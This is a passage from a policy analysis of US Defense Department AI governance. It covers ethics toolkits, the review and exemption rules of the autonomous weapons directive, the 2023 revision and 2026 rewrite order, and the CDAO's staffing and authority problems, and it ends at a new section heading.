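Critics of voluntary tools argue that such tools change practice only when a decision depends on the answers. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) provides some experimental support. In the study, 63 students and 105 professional developers responded to eleven short ethical dilemmas. Telling some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had no observable effect on their answers. A code is vaguer than a worksheet, though, so the result bears more on the five principles than on the toolkits.

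Research on checklists is more encouraging. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that a checklist could turn improvised habits into a regular process and give more influence to people who already wanted to raise concerns, but that an organisation's culture could affect whether it worked. They studied what practitioners wanted and expected, and did not measure whether the checklist changed any product.

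Much other work in this field produces new tools. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), for instance, built a bank of questions that links detailed risks to broader ones, so that different people's assessments aren't isolated from each other. That could make a long list like the CDAO's easier to manage, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to use the list.

Making an assessment compulsory doesn't guarantee a good one. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, compared two federal departments that were putting radio chips into travel documents. The same law required both to assess the effect on privacy. The Department of Homeland Security took the assessment much more seriously than the State Department did. Bamberger and Mulligan credit Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff and some independence. They compared only two cases, so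 other differences between the departments could also have mattered.

New York City went further and required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law. A compulsory toolkit would have the same weakness if program offices could decide whether it applied to them.

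So the critics' claim is too strong, because a voluntary checklist can help people who already want to use it, and making it compulsory can produce empty paperwork. The Defense Innovation Unit's pilot suggests that a competent reader matters as much as a formal requirement. But at deployment, most companies hesitated to share their plans unless they had to, which supports the critics.

There are also good reasons to keep the tools voluntary. The CDAO can revise a toolkit much faster than the department can issue a directive, which is valuable when the technology changes every few months. A fixed set of compulsory questions would be a poor fit for a department that uses AI for both promotions and targeting. People are also more candid when their answers can't be used against them, and the Unit wanted companies to feel able to report weaknesses without legal or contractual penalty.

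However, candour and flexibility help the department learn only if someone collects the answers, and the CDAO has no routine way to see them. As a possible compromise, the department could make the short list of gates compulsory, name an official outside the project to read the answers, and leave the rest of the toolkit optional. Some projects would still treat the gates as paperwork, but someone who could act on a missed benchmark would at least hear about it.

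Autonomous weapons projects come closest to this arrangement. Directive 3000.09 requires them to show that they have plans to stay consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway, and the CDAO's guide offers the toolkit as one way to do so. A weapon team's file could therefore reach senior officials who can refuse approval.

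## How does the autonomous weapons directive work, and has its review ever constrained a weapon?

Directive 3000.09 backs the AI Ethical Principles with named officials who can stop a project by refusing to sign, which the principles lack elsewhere in the department. Three officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before fielding. But there is no public evidence that they have ever rejected, delayed or changed a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, and in 2023 an official declined to say whether any had.

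### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive classifies weapons by who chooses the target, regardless of how advanced the software is. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets but whose attacks an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

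A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer the last part of the flight. Homing missiles that nobody can recall after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews fire them in a way that makes it likely the seeker will detect only the selected target.

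A specific target group has to be a particular set of things, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of tank. If an operator tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the operator has not selected a target in the directive's sense, so the drone is autonomous.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one at a time. If they may, the operator's choice of target becomes something close to "any tank in this area".

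The classification also depends on how the department intends to use a weapon. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each attack, according to Just Security. That rule makes the Altius semi-autonomous, but the same aircraft would be autonomous if the rule were dropped, which could take only a change to a software setting and a page of orders.

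### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the text doesn't specify a level. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the standard requires people to take part in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it by hand. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or ask its operator for further input if it cannot finish an attack within the period and area its commander intended.

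The directive does not require a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack, though people often say it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made this point about the 2012 version, and it remains true of the 2023 version. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that led the revision, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) that his office left the phrase out on purpose. The department does promise a human in the loop for decisions about nuclear weapons, but in a different policy.

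Horowitz illustrates the difference with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. A sailor normally controls it. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the sailor can switch on an automatic mode, and the gun selects and shoots at targets by itself. People exercise judgment when a commander authorises the system and when the sailor turns on that mode, but nobody approves the individual shots.

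In June 2026 a department official nevertheless told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that an operator has always been in the loop. The directive contains no such statement. The claim could be true of past practice if "in the loop" includes the sailor who switches on the Phalanx, but it is false if the phrase means that a person has approved every target. Either way, an official's description of past practice does not oblige anyone to continue it.

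### Who has to approve

Senior review has two stages, one before development and one before fielding, and three officials must all approve at each stage. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

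They check plans and designs before development, and results before fielding:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | The weapon, its training and its tactics have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
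| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| AI Ethical Principles | Plans exist to stay consistent with them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

The fourth row, new in the 2023 version, is probably the department's strongest link between the principles and an actual decision. AI in other weapons must also follow the principles, but no senior official has to verify that it does.

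The first stage of review comes fairly late, because formal development begins only after an early design review or, for the largest programmes, at a decision point called Milestone B. Research, prototypes and early experiments before then need no senior review. The second stage, before fielding, is harder to avoid because the directive defines fielding as any operational use, including that of prototypes. A service therefore cannot call an autonomous drone an experiment and send it into combat without review.

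The 2023 revision also created a working group to support the reviewers. Its members come from the Joint Staff, the CDAO and the offices for policy, acquisition, research, law and testing. The group can tell a service whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the service asks.

This lets the organisation that wants the weapon decide first whether it needs review. The military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit any weapon that needs approval, and the department's acquisition guidance must require them to document any claim that a weapon is exempt. But the directive does not clearly require anyone outside the project to check that claim. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association raised a similar concern with Human Rights Watch (2023), which asked the department to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs review.

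### The exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack.

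The last three exemptions cover only weapons aimed at objects. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs senior review unless an earlier approval covers it or the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. Exempt weapons must still pass the department's ordinary testing and legal review.

Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the directive does not define urgency. In the 2012 version, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version omits that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to review the legality of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Department of Defense to notify Congress of any waiver.

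### Three imagined weapons

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A "yes" to any of the first four questions sends the weapon to the ordinary acquisition process.

| Question | Ship's missile defence | Drone whose operator picks each target | Loitering munition that picks its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No, it has an automatic mode | Yes | No |
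| Is it a supervised defence of a crewed platform or base against objects? | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Is it a supervised defence of an uncrewed vehicle or vessel against objects? | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects? | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| Result | No senior review | No senior review | Senior review |

The missile defence system resembles the Phalanx. On a ship with no crew, it would fail the second question but pass the third, as long as an operator could intervene remotely. The 2012 rules would have required senior review of that deployment.

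If an enemy jams the drone's radio link a kilometre from its target, the drone can still fly on and hit the target its operator chose, and it remains semi-autonomous. If engineers add a mode that searches for another target when the first disappears, the drone becomes autonomous and probably needs review.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle an area until it finds something to attack. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Horowitz describes one that flies to an area, compares objects there with the images of Russian tanks it was trained on, and strikes when it finds a match. Its operator has chosen only a type of tank, which is too broad to count as a target. An abort button would make the munition operator-supervised, but it would still need review because it is used to attack rather than defend.

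Its sponsor might describe it differently, though. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles relied heavily on the word "defending". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies through enemy territory and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near some tanks, it could fight them without senior approval. The tanks would count as objects even though they have people inside.

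### What the 2023 revision changed

When the department released the revision, Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and the first version dated from November 2012. The definition of an autonomous weapon and the two stages of review stayed almost the same. The revision added the flow chart, the working group and the AI Ethical Principles, which did not exist in 2012. It also added geographical limits on attacks to the existing time limits.

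Some of the changes loosened the rules. One exempted weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Another extended the exemption for defending bases to networked weapons, which can be some distance from the place they protect. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network failed, such a weapon might keep firing with no supervisor able to see what it was doing. Continued firing could save a base under missile attack, but it could also cause accidents like those of 2003, when American Patriot air defence batteries fired in error.

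The revision also dropped a rule about lost communications. In 2012 the department required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they could not choose new targets if they lost contact with their operators. Dropping the rule may mainly have made the directive less clear, because a drone designed to choose new targets would count as autonomous under the 2023 definitions anyway.

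Human Rights Watch found weaker language in several places in the 2023 text. The 2012 text said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, whereas the 2023 text says they will provide "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch also objected to a new definition of "unintended engagement", which it feared would leave out indirect harm to civilians, such as from damaged infrastructure. That concern seems overstated, since the new definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage.

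Klare told Breaking Defense that the revision gave commanders and project managers "a green light" to build these weapons, because they now knew which steps to follow and which criteria to meet. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS agreed that the old version had not explained how to start a review. A clearer process can make approval easier and still be a better safeguard, if people had previously avoided review because they were unsure how it worked.

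### What the department has disclosed

The clearest statement about the review's use came in 2019, when a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through senior review. The directive was then more than six years old. The statement does not show whether the department had waived the review for any weapon.

The department became less forthcoming after the revision. At a briefing for campaign groups on 30 January 2023, an official would not confirm whether any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 rules. The official said the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see how the directive applied to them, and could not comment on individual systems.

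Replicator looked like the programme most likely to put a weapon through the directive's senior review. Deputy Secretary Hicks launched it in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that it could speed up decisions about weapons that kill without an operator's approval. But the department has not said publicly whether any Replicator drone underwent senior review or received a waiver.

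At least one weapon bought for Replicator, the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, may not have needed either. Just Security reports that operators largely piloted earlier versions themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, which would make it semi-autonomous. The same could be true of much of the programme, since a drone can navigate, fly in formation and track objects by itself without choosing what to attack.

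The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a much larger effort, has since replaced Replicator. It began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security found no reports that the military had authorised one for offensive use.

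Congress may know more than the public, because the defence authorisation act for 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Deterrence, exemptions or secrecy?

The directive may deter people from proposing weapons that would need review, which could explain the lack of public cases. The best evidence comes from Horowitz, who writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were banned and that fear of bureaucracy held projects back. He was well placed to know, and his account reflects poorly on a policy his own office was responsible for. But he names no project that was abandoned or redesigned for this reason. Anduril might require operators to approve each Altius attack because of the directive, or because customers don't yet trust the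 software to choose targets.

If the directive deters people because they misunderstand it, that deterrence is a poor safeguard. It would discourage reliable weapons as much as dangerous ones, and it would fade as officials came to understand the text. Horowitz has been trying to correct the misunderstanding.

It's also possible that few weapons needed review. Guided missiles and most armed drones are semi-autonomous, and existing autonomous weapons mostly defend ships and bases. In early 2023, even advanced projects such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones, were still experimental and had not reached the first stage of review. This explanation fits the 2019 statement well without assuming hidden cases or frightened program managers.

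The remaining possibility is that reviews have taken place in secret. This cannot explain the record before 2019 unless the spokesperson was wrong. It is more plausible for the years since, because the department once answered a question about the total but refused to answer campaigners in 2023. A review after 2019 could explain that refusal, but so could a more cautious press policy.

The evidence suggests that the review had little to do before 2019 because few weapons fell within it, though it may also have deterred some projects. Outsiders can't tell how much it has done since then. Given the money now going into autonomous weapons, at least one project has probably needed review or come close to it. The department could settle much of the question by publishing how many weapons it has approved, refused and waived each year, without naming them. In 2019 it gave the equivalent of such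 a figure, which was zero.

### The critics and Horowitz's defence

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic object that the directive prohibits nothing. Senior officials can approve a weapon that selects people as targets, or the Deputy Secretary can waive the review. The two organisations want a ban on weapons that target people or operate without "meaningful human control", and want the department to be open about its reviews. They also note that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

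Horowitz replies that the review requires only what should be expected of any weapon, such as reliable performance and compliance with the law. An autonomous weapon that could not be used lawfully would fail the legal review. He argues that armed forces have strong reasons of their own to want reliable weapons, because unreliable ones endanger the people who depend on them. An additional review by senior officials can then give soldiers more confidence in an unfamiliar weapon.

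His argument about incentives is convincing for failures that harm the weapon's own side, such as a drone that misses or turns back towards its base. It is weaker for failures that harm civilians, who have no say in what the military buys. If the review only repeats requirements that every weapon must already meet, its value depends on whether the three officials apply more scrutiny than a weapon would ordinarily get. There are no public cases that would let outsiders check this.

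Horowitz also points out that the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons, while human responsibility for killing comes mainly from other policies and the law of war. Those rules require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. On his account, changing the directive would not by itself remove people from decisions to kill. This is less reassuring to anyone who doubts that the department will follow those other rules, a problem Horowitz regards as much wider than AI.

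The two sides partly agree on legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, on the grounds that this would keep the military effective. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by, for example, passing a law that makes people central to decisions about force. The two sides may disagree about how much human involvement such a law should require. Congress was still debating its own bills.

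*Defining Autonomy* raises the separate objection that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and missiles, while software increasingly decides which of them should attack what. It proposes that the definition cover any software that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands other weapons. Horowitz shares some of this concern. He told Schneider he worries less about drone swarms than about senior commanders who trust AI tools too much when those tools recommend a course of action. Such tools may not count as weapons, in which case the directive does not cover them.

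### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a broad order to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. A yearly review makes sense for a fast-moving technology, since the existing cycle could leave the text unchanged for a decade, but it also gives each administration more chances to weaken the rules.

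Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth a week later. He was concerned that the order aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and allowed little time to study the risks. He asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

- How would the new text prevent autonomous weapons and AI targeting advice from causing friendly fire?
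- Had the department assessed whether adversaries might exploit accidents to turn allies against American bases?
- How would it guard against enemies who tamper with weapons to cause such accidents?
- What would protect civilians in the countries that host American forces?
- Did the department brief allies about autonomous weapons on their territory?
- Who was responsible for reducing civilian harm, and did the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own staff for this?

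These are good questions about consequences, but none covers how many weapons have gone through senior review or whether the review would survive. Gallego told NOTUS later in June that he had not yet received a reply, and no answer has since become public.

The department had not published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 version is the latest public text. The department may still be complying with the order, because its normal process takes about 160 working days and the President allowed a little over 60. At the normal pace, even a draft that entered review on the day of the order would come out in late January 2027. The department must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so they could learn of a new text before the public does.

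Meanwhile, the department is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and use autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced the plans on 30 September, and a memorandum of 30 November set October 2027 as the target for the command's first operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command is meant to have some of the powers of a military service, and officials planned to discuss with Congress its authority to buy equipment by the end of December.

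If the Autonomous Warfare Command gets that authority, the 2023 directive will have a gap. The directive requires senior review across the whole department, but it gives the duty to submit weapons to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. Its drafters did not expect other combatant commands to develop their own weapons, so those commands' duty is to use weapons as approved. Unless the new text adds the Autonomous Warfare Command to the list, the organisation with the most autonomous weapons could have no explicit duty to submit them for review.

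## Why could the responsible office not carry the plan through?

The CDAO led on Responsible AI for the whole department but had no authority over anyone outside its own office. It could issue policy after long consultation, but otherwise it had to persuade the components to act. It went without a charter for most of its first three years, changed leaders often and had too few staff. For several months it also stopped holding the council meetings where components exchanged information. Most of these problems began before the change of administration in January 2025, and some got worse afterwards.

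### What the CDAO could order

Hicks signed the CDAO's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), in November 2024. It puts the CDAO in charge of policy on AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems do what they should, which includes applying the AI Ethical Principles. The CDAO's power over other offices depends on the subject:

| Subject | What the 2024 charter lets the CDAO do |
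|---|---|
| AI policy for the department | Issue instructions that give duties to components, after full consultation |
| Information from components | Obtain reports, under the department's rules for collecting them |
| Requirements | Advise the Joint Requirements Oversight Council |
| Engineering and buying | Offer guidance and help, together with the under secretaries in charge |
| Technology budgets | Inform the Chief Information Officer, who certifies them |
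| Staff and projects | Direct its own |

The CDAO can issue instructions, and it could have drafted one that made every program office write a testable requirement for each principle. But other offices would have commented on the draft before it was issued, and any duty for Army officials would have had to go through the Secretary of the Army. A component that disliked the duty would have had plenty of time to weaken it. Since January 2026, such an instruction has also normally needed the signature of the under secretary above the CDAO.

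The charter also lets the CDAO obtain reports from components. It could therefore probably have asked to see completed toolkit assessments.

On any single project, the CDAO can only advise. Suppose the Army's program office left the warning about unfamiliar pictures out of the contract for its hypothetical image tool. The CDAO could point out the omission, but it could not order a fix, withhold the money or stop the Army from fielding the tool.

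The Pathway's 64 lines of effort therefore relied on the authority of Deputy Secretary Hicks. In May 2022 Jane Pinelis, then chief of AI assurance at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the plan was awaiting Hicks's signature and would give various organisations "very specific actions", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Closing in on 'Ethical' AI Implementation* (2022). Pinelis also called Responsible AI "everybody's job". According to Breaking Defense (2022), if a component fell behind, the Responsible AI Working Council was to report the problem to the more senior CDAO Council, which would report to Hicks. This could work as long as the Working Council met and Hicks wanted to hear from it.

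### The late charter

Hicks set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for the office's charter in the memorandum that launched the office that February, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). Two years after that deadline, the charter and a companion instruction on AI were still drafts, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Officials blamed the amount of consultation involved and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy.

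Meanwhile, the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer, who is responsible for the department's information systems, disagreed about who did what. The 2022 memorandum had told the CDAO to create "enabling digital infrastructure", but the two offices understood "infrastructure" differently, particularly for cloud systems that include AI. Both worried that their duties overlapped. Hicks had tried to prevent this by leaving core infrastructure to the Chief Information Officer while the CDAO helped set requirements, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Reveals More Details for New Chief Digital and AI Officer*.

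The Inspector General also found more than 60 directives, memorandums and other documents that still formally belonged to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO. The draft charter and instruction would have cancelled or absorbed only six.

These findings concern AI policy in general. The CDAO's lead on Responsible AI was clearer, because the Pathway stated it and the 2022 memorandum had given the CDAO the powers of the organisations merged into it. So the missing charter probably harmed the plan only indirectly, because an office has more difficulty persuading components to spend money on its priorities while a more established office disputes its role.

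The CDAO neither accepted nor rejected the Inspector General's recommendations. It proposed another explanation, that the department's "organizationally siloed structure" might be keeping components from using AI uniformly. The Inspector General had not studied that question and declined to add the claim.

Outside pressure seems to have helped. The CDAO included an overdue implementation plan for its 2023 data and AI strategy in its reply, and Hicks signed the charter four days after the evaluation came out. An Inspector General's office official told Federal News Network that the office's involvement had helped the CDAO finish the plan.

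The charter was then in effect for less than nine months before the next Deputy Secretary, Stephen Feinberg, ordered a review of it. In August 2026, officials told GAO that they were still coordinating the revised charter and a companion policy on the roles of components in AI work, and that they expected to finish by April 2027. In March 2022, GAO had recommended that the department define those roles, and the department had agreed, so defining them will have taken five years if the policy is finished on time.

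That recommendation is the only one of the seven GAO made in 2022 that the department has not carried out. The department met the other six largely with strategies, roadmaps, guidance and a memorandum on terminology, most of which a central office could produce. The remaining one requires the services to agree on who does what.

### Three homes in seven years

The department also kept moving the office in charge of AI. In June 2018 the department placed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under the Chief Information Officer and told it to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Center's first Responsible AI chief, Alka Patel, arrived in early 2020, soon after Esper adopted the principles.

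Patel left in October 2021, the month the Pathway was due. Several weeks later the department announced that it would merge the Center into the CDAO. The department took nearly nine months to name Patel's successor, Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*. The job therefore had no permanent holder for almost the whole time the Pathway was late. Others kept the work going, but the vacancy probably made it harder.

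The 2022 merger moved AI higher in the department, with the CDAO reporting to the Deputy Secretary. Hicks later said the change was meant to produce an "empowered" officer. It also gave Responsible AI a short route to the person who had ordered the plan. But the new office had to combine four organisations with different jobs, and FedScoop reported that it inherited more than 20 working groups and similar bodies. In May 2023 DefenseScoop obtained internal documents suggesting that some staff were deeply dissatisfied with how senior leaders ran the office.

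The office's leaders changed often. John Sherman, the Chief Information Officer, was the first acting head. Craig Martell, the first permanent head, resigned in early 2024. Radha Plumb served from that April until January 2025, and Douglas Matty took over in April 2025. Matty left after eight months to work on missile defence, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025), and another acting head replaced him.

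Many others left in 2025. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* names several senior people who had left by that spring, including Bonnie Evangelista, the former acting deputy for acquisition and assurance. Some took the Trump administration's offers to resign, and others chose to go. One official called the organisation "clearly in crisis". A defence official replied that many of the changes matched staff more closely to the office's functions. The office's chief technology officer directorate also disappeared that year, according to budget documents reported by DefenseScoop.

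The Responsible AI Division still had a chief during these departures. Staheli had moved to the White House science office, and by July 2025 Matthew Johnson, who had presented the toolkit the year before, held the job, according to CDAO's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson* (2025). None of the senior officials DefenseScoop listed as leaving worked in the division, but it lost many senior colleagues who might have supported it.

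On 14 August 2025 Feinberg put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* reports that the memorandum's aims included faster delivery and closer ties between AI research and operational use. A defence official said the move would add no "additional review layers or bureaucratic processes". One former official told Breaking Defense that the move would be great if it meant AI was becoming a normal part of the department's work, since every service already had its own AI organisation (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, 2025).

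Other former officials disagreed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that moving an office away from the Deputy Secretary signals that it is not a priority. Horowitz called the move "pretty risky". The Congressional Research Service describes it as "an effective demotion" and cites the Defense Innovation Unit as a precedent. The Unit once reported to the same under secretary, which senior officials reportedly said had reduced its influence. Congress later required the Unit's director to report directly to the Secretary.

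Shanahan and Horowitz worried that the department would adopt AI too slowly, which is a separate concern from whether it would adopt AI responsibly. The change could in theory have helped or hurt Responsible AI. An under secretary can sign instructions, and this one helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. If Michael had made the AI Ethical Principles a priority, the division might have gained a more powerful sponsor than the CDAO. Otherwise, the change put one more official between the division and the Deputy Secretary.

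### Seven empty posts

According to Bot Mutiny's account of GAO's October 2026 report, a 2023 department memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026, only three were filled. CDAO officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the rest or add staff while it was restructuring.

Three people could keep a website running and answer some questions from components, but they could not follow 378 uses of AI, or 126 each. Even ten people would have had about 38 each, so the department never meant the division to examine every project closely. Ten people could still have looked into the risky ones and chased components for overdue work.

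The division's duties grew as well. By the time the department had begun using the name Department of War, the division was also leading "red teaming" of the most advanced AI models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. Its chief chaired a White House working group on AI assurance, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*. Both are useful jobs for Responsible AI experts, but they leave less time for the Pathway.

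Explaining the wider shortage, Michael told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that good engineers had left the CDAO because it was not producing usable capabilities, and that they were hard to replace because AI companies pay so well. The pay gap affects ethicists and testers as well as engineers. But it doesn't fully explain the seven vacancies, since the officials who spoke to GAO also blamed the restructuring, which was the department's own choice.

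In December 2023, GAO found a related problem that extended beyond the CDAO. The department could not identify its AI workforce, and the work was stalled rather than just delayed because nobody was responsible for the remaining steps, such as marking the relevant jobs in personnel databases. GAO recommended that the CDAO assign the responsibility and set a timeline, and that the department make its personnel plans consistent.

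The department partly agreed. In August 2024 it promised to mark the jobs by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money to do it all. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. It counts the recommendation on personnel plans as partly addressed, because the department had aligned some of its plans but still used terms such as "digital talent" and "innovation workforce" inconsistently. All three recommendations remain open.

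### The council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Working Council, which had written the Pathway, remained the department's permanent working-level group on Responsible AI, and the components could compare their work on the plan there. It did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including the generative AI toolkit and, as EconoTimes reports, a government-wide effort on managing AI risk. The people who should have run the council may well have been busy with these two projects, which also concerned Responsible AI.

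Bot Mutiny reports that officials from four components told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own system of AI governance and found it hard to learn what other components were doing. These complaints are minor, and nobody linked the gap to a faulty or dangerous system. But other components had probably already solved some of the Air Force's problems, and a regular meeting would have been an easy way to find out.

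The gap also overlapped with GAO's survey of ten uses of AI in the summer of 2025. When some respondents reported no matching requirements or were unsure about monitoring, the council had not met for at least five months. The components were therefore getting less help than the Pathway had intended when GAO surveyed them, though this doesn't prove that the gap caused those answers.

The Working Council has no charter setting out its members' roles or how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it could lapse again. Hicks set deadlines for writing the Pathway when she created the council in 2021, but those had long passed. The CDAO's 2024 charter requires the CDAO to chair the CDAO Council but does not mention the Working Council. So when the meetings stopped, the CDAO broke no schedule, and a component that wanted another meeting could not cite a rule requiring one.

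If a charter required the council to meet every three months, a missed meeting would be easy to notice. The charter could also name a deputy to run the council when its chair was busy and specify which problems had to go to a more senior official. It would not provide staff to prepare the meetings or make a component follow the council's advice.

### The department's defence

CDAO officials told GAO that their approach is "federated" and collaborative. The main argument for this approach is that components differ. An agency that analyses satellite images and a Marine unit that uses AI in combat need different tests, and each knows its own work better than a central office could. A central office with power over every project could also become a bottleneck, especially one with ten posts.

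This is a good argument for letting components write their own tests, but it does not excuse the council's lapse, because a federated system depends on its members sharing what they learn. The lapse did more harm than it would have done to an office that can give orders, since the CDAO had few other ways to influence the components. In its 2024 reply to the Inspector General, the CDAO blamed the department's silos for uneven progress, which suggests that it understood the danger.

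Several of these problems predate the second Trump administration, which began in January 2025: the missing charter, the dispute with the Chief Information Officer, the long vacancy at the head of Responsible AI and the failure to define the AI workforce. The council had also stopped meeting by then. The wave of departures and the CDAO's loss of its direct line to the Deputy Secretary came afterwards. The seven vacancies are harder to date, because there is no public figure for how many of the ten posts were filled at the start of 2025.

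In October 2026, GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. EconoTimes reports that GAO set no completion date and listed both as open later that month. The charter should be easier, because a few people could write it in a few weeks. To fill the posts, the CDAO would have to change the hiring outlook it had given GAO and find specialists willing to join an office that was still being reorganised.

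## Why do the principles often fail to become requirements, contract terms and tests?

A program office buys what its requirement describes, pays for what the contract lists, and tests against both. It can leave the AI Ethical Principles out at any of these points, because writing them in takes time and money and there is no department-wide guidance on how to do it. The gaps matter most once a system is in use. In the 2026 Iran war, the department relied on Maven, its best-known AI system, and a missile strike killed more than a hundred children at a school, though it is still unclear whether AI contributed.

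### Who writes a requirement

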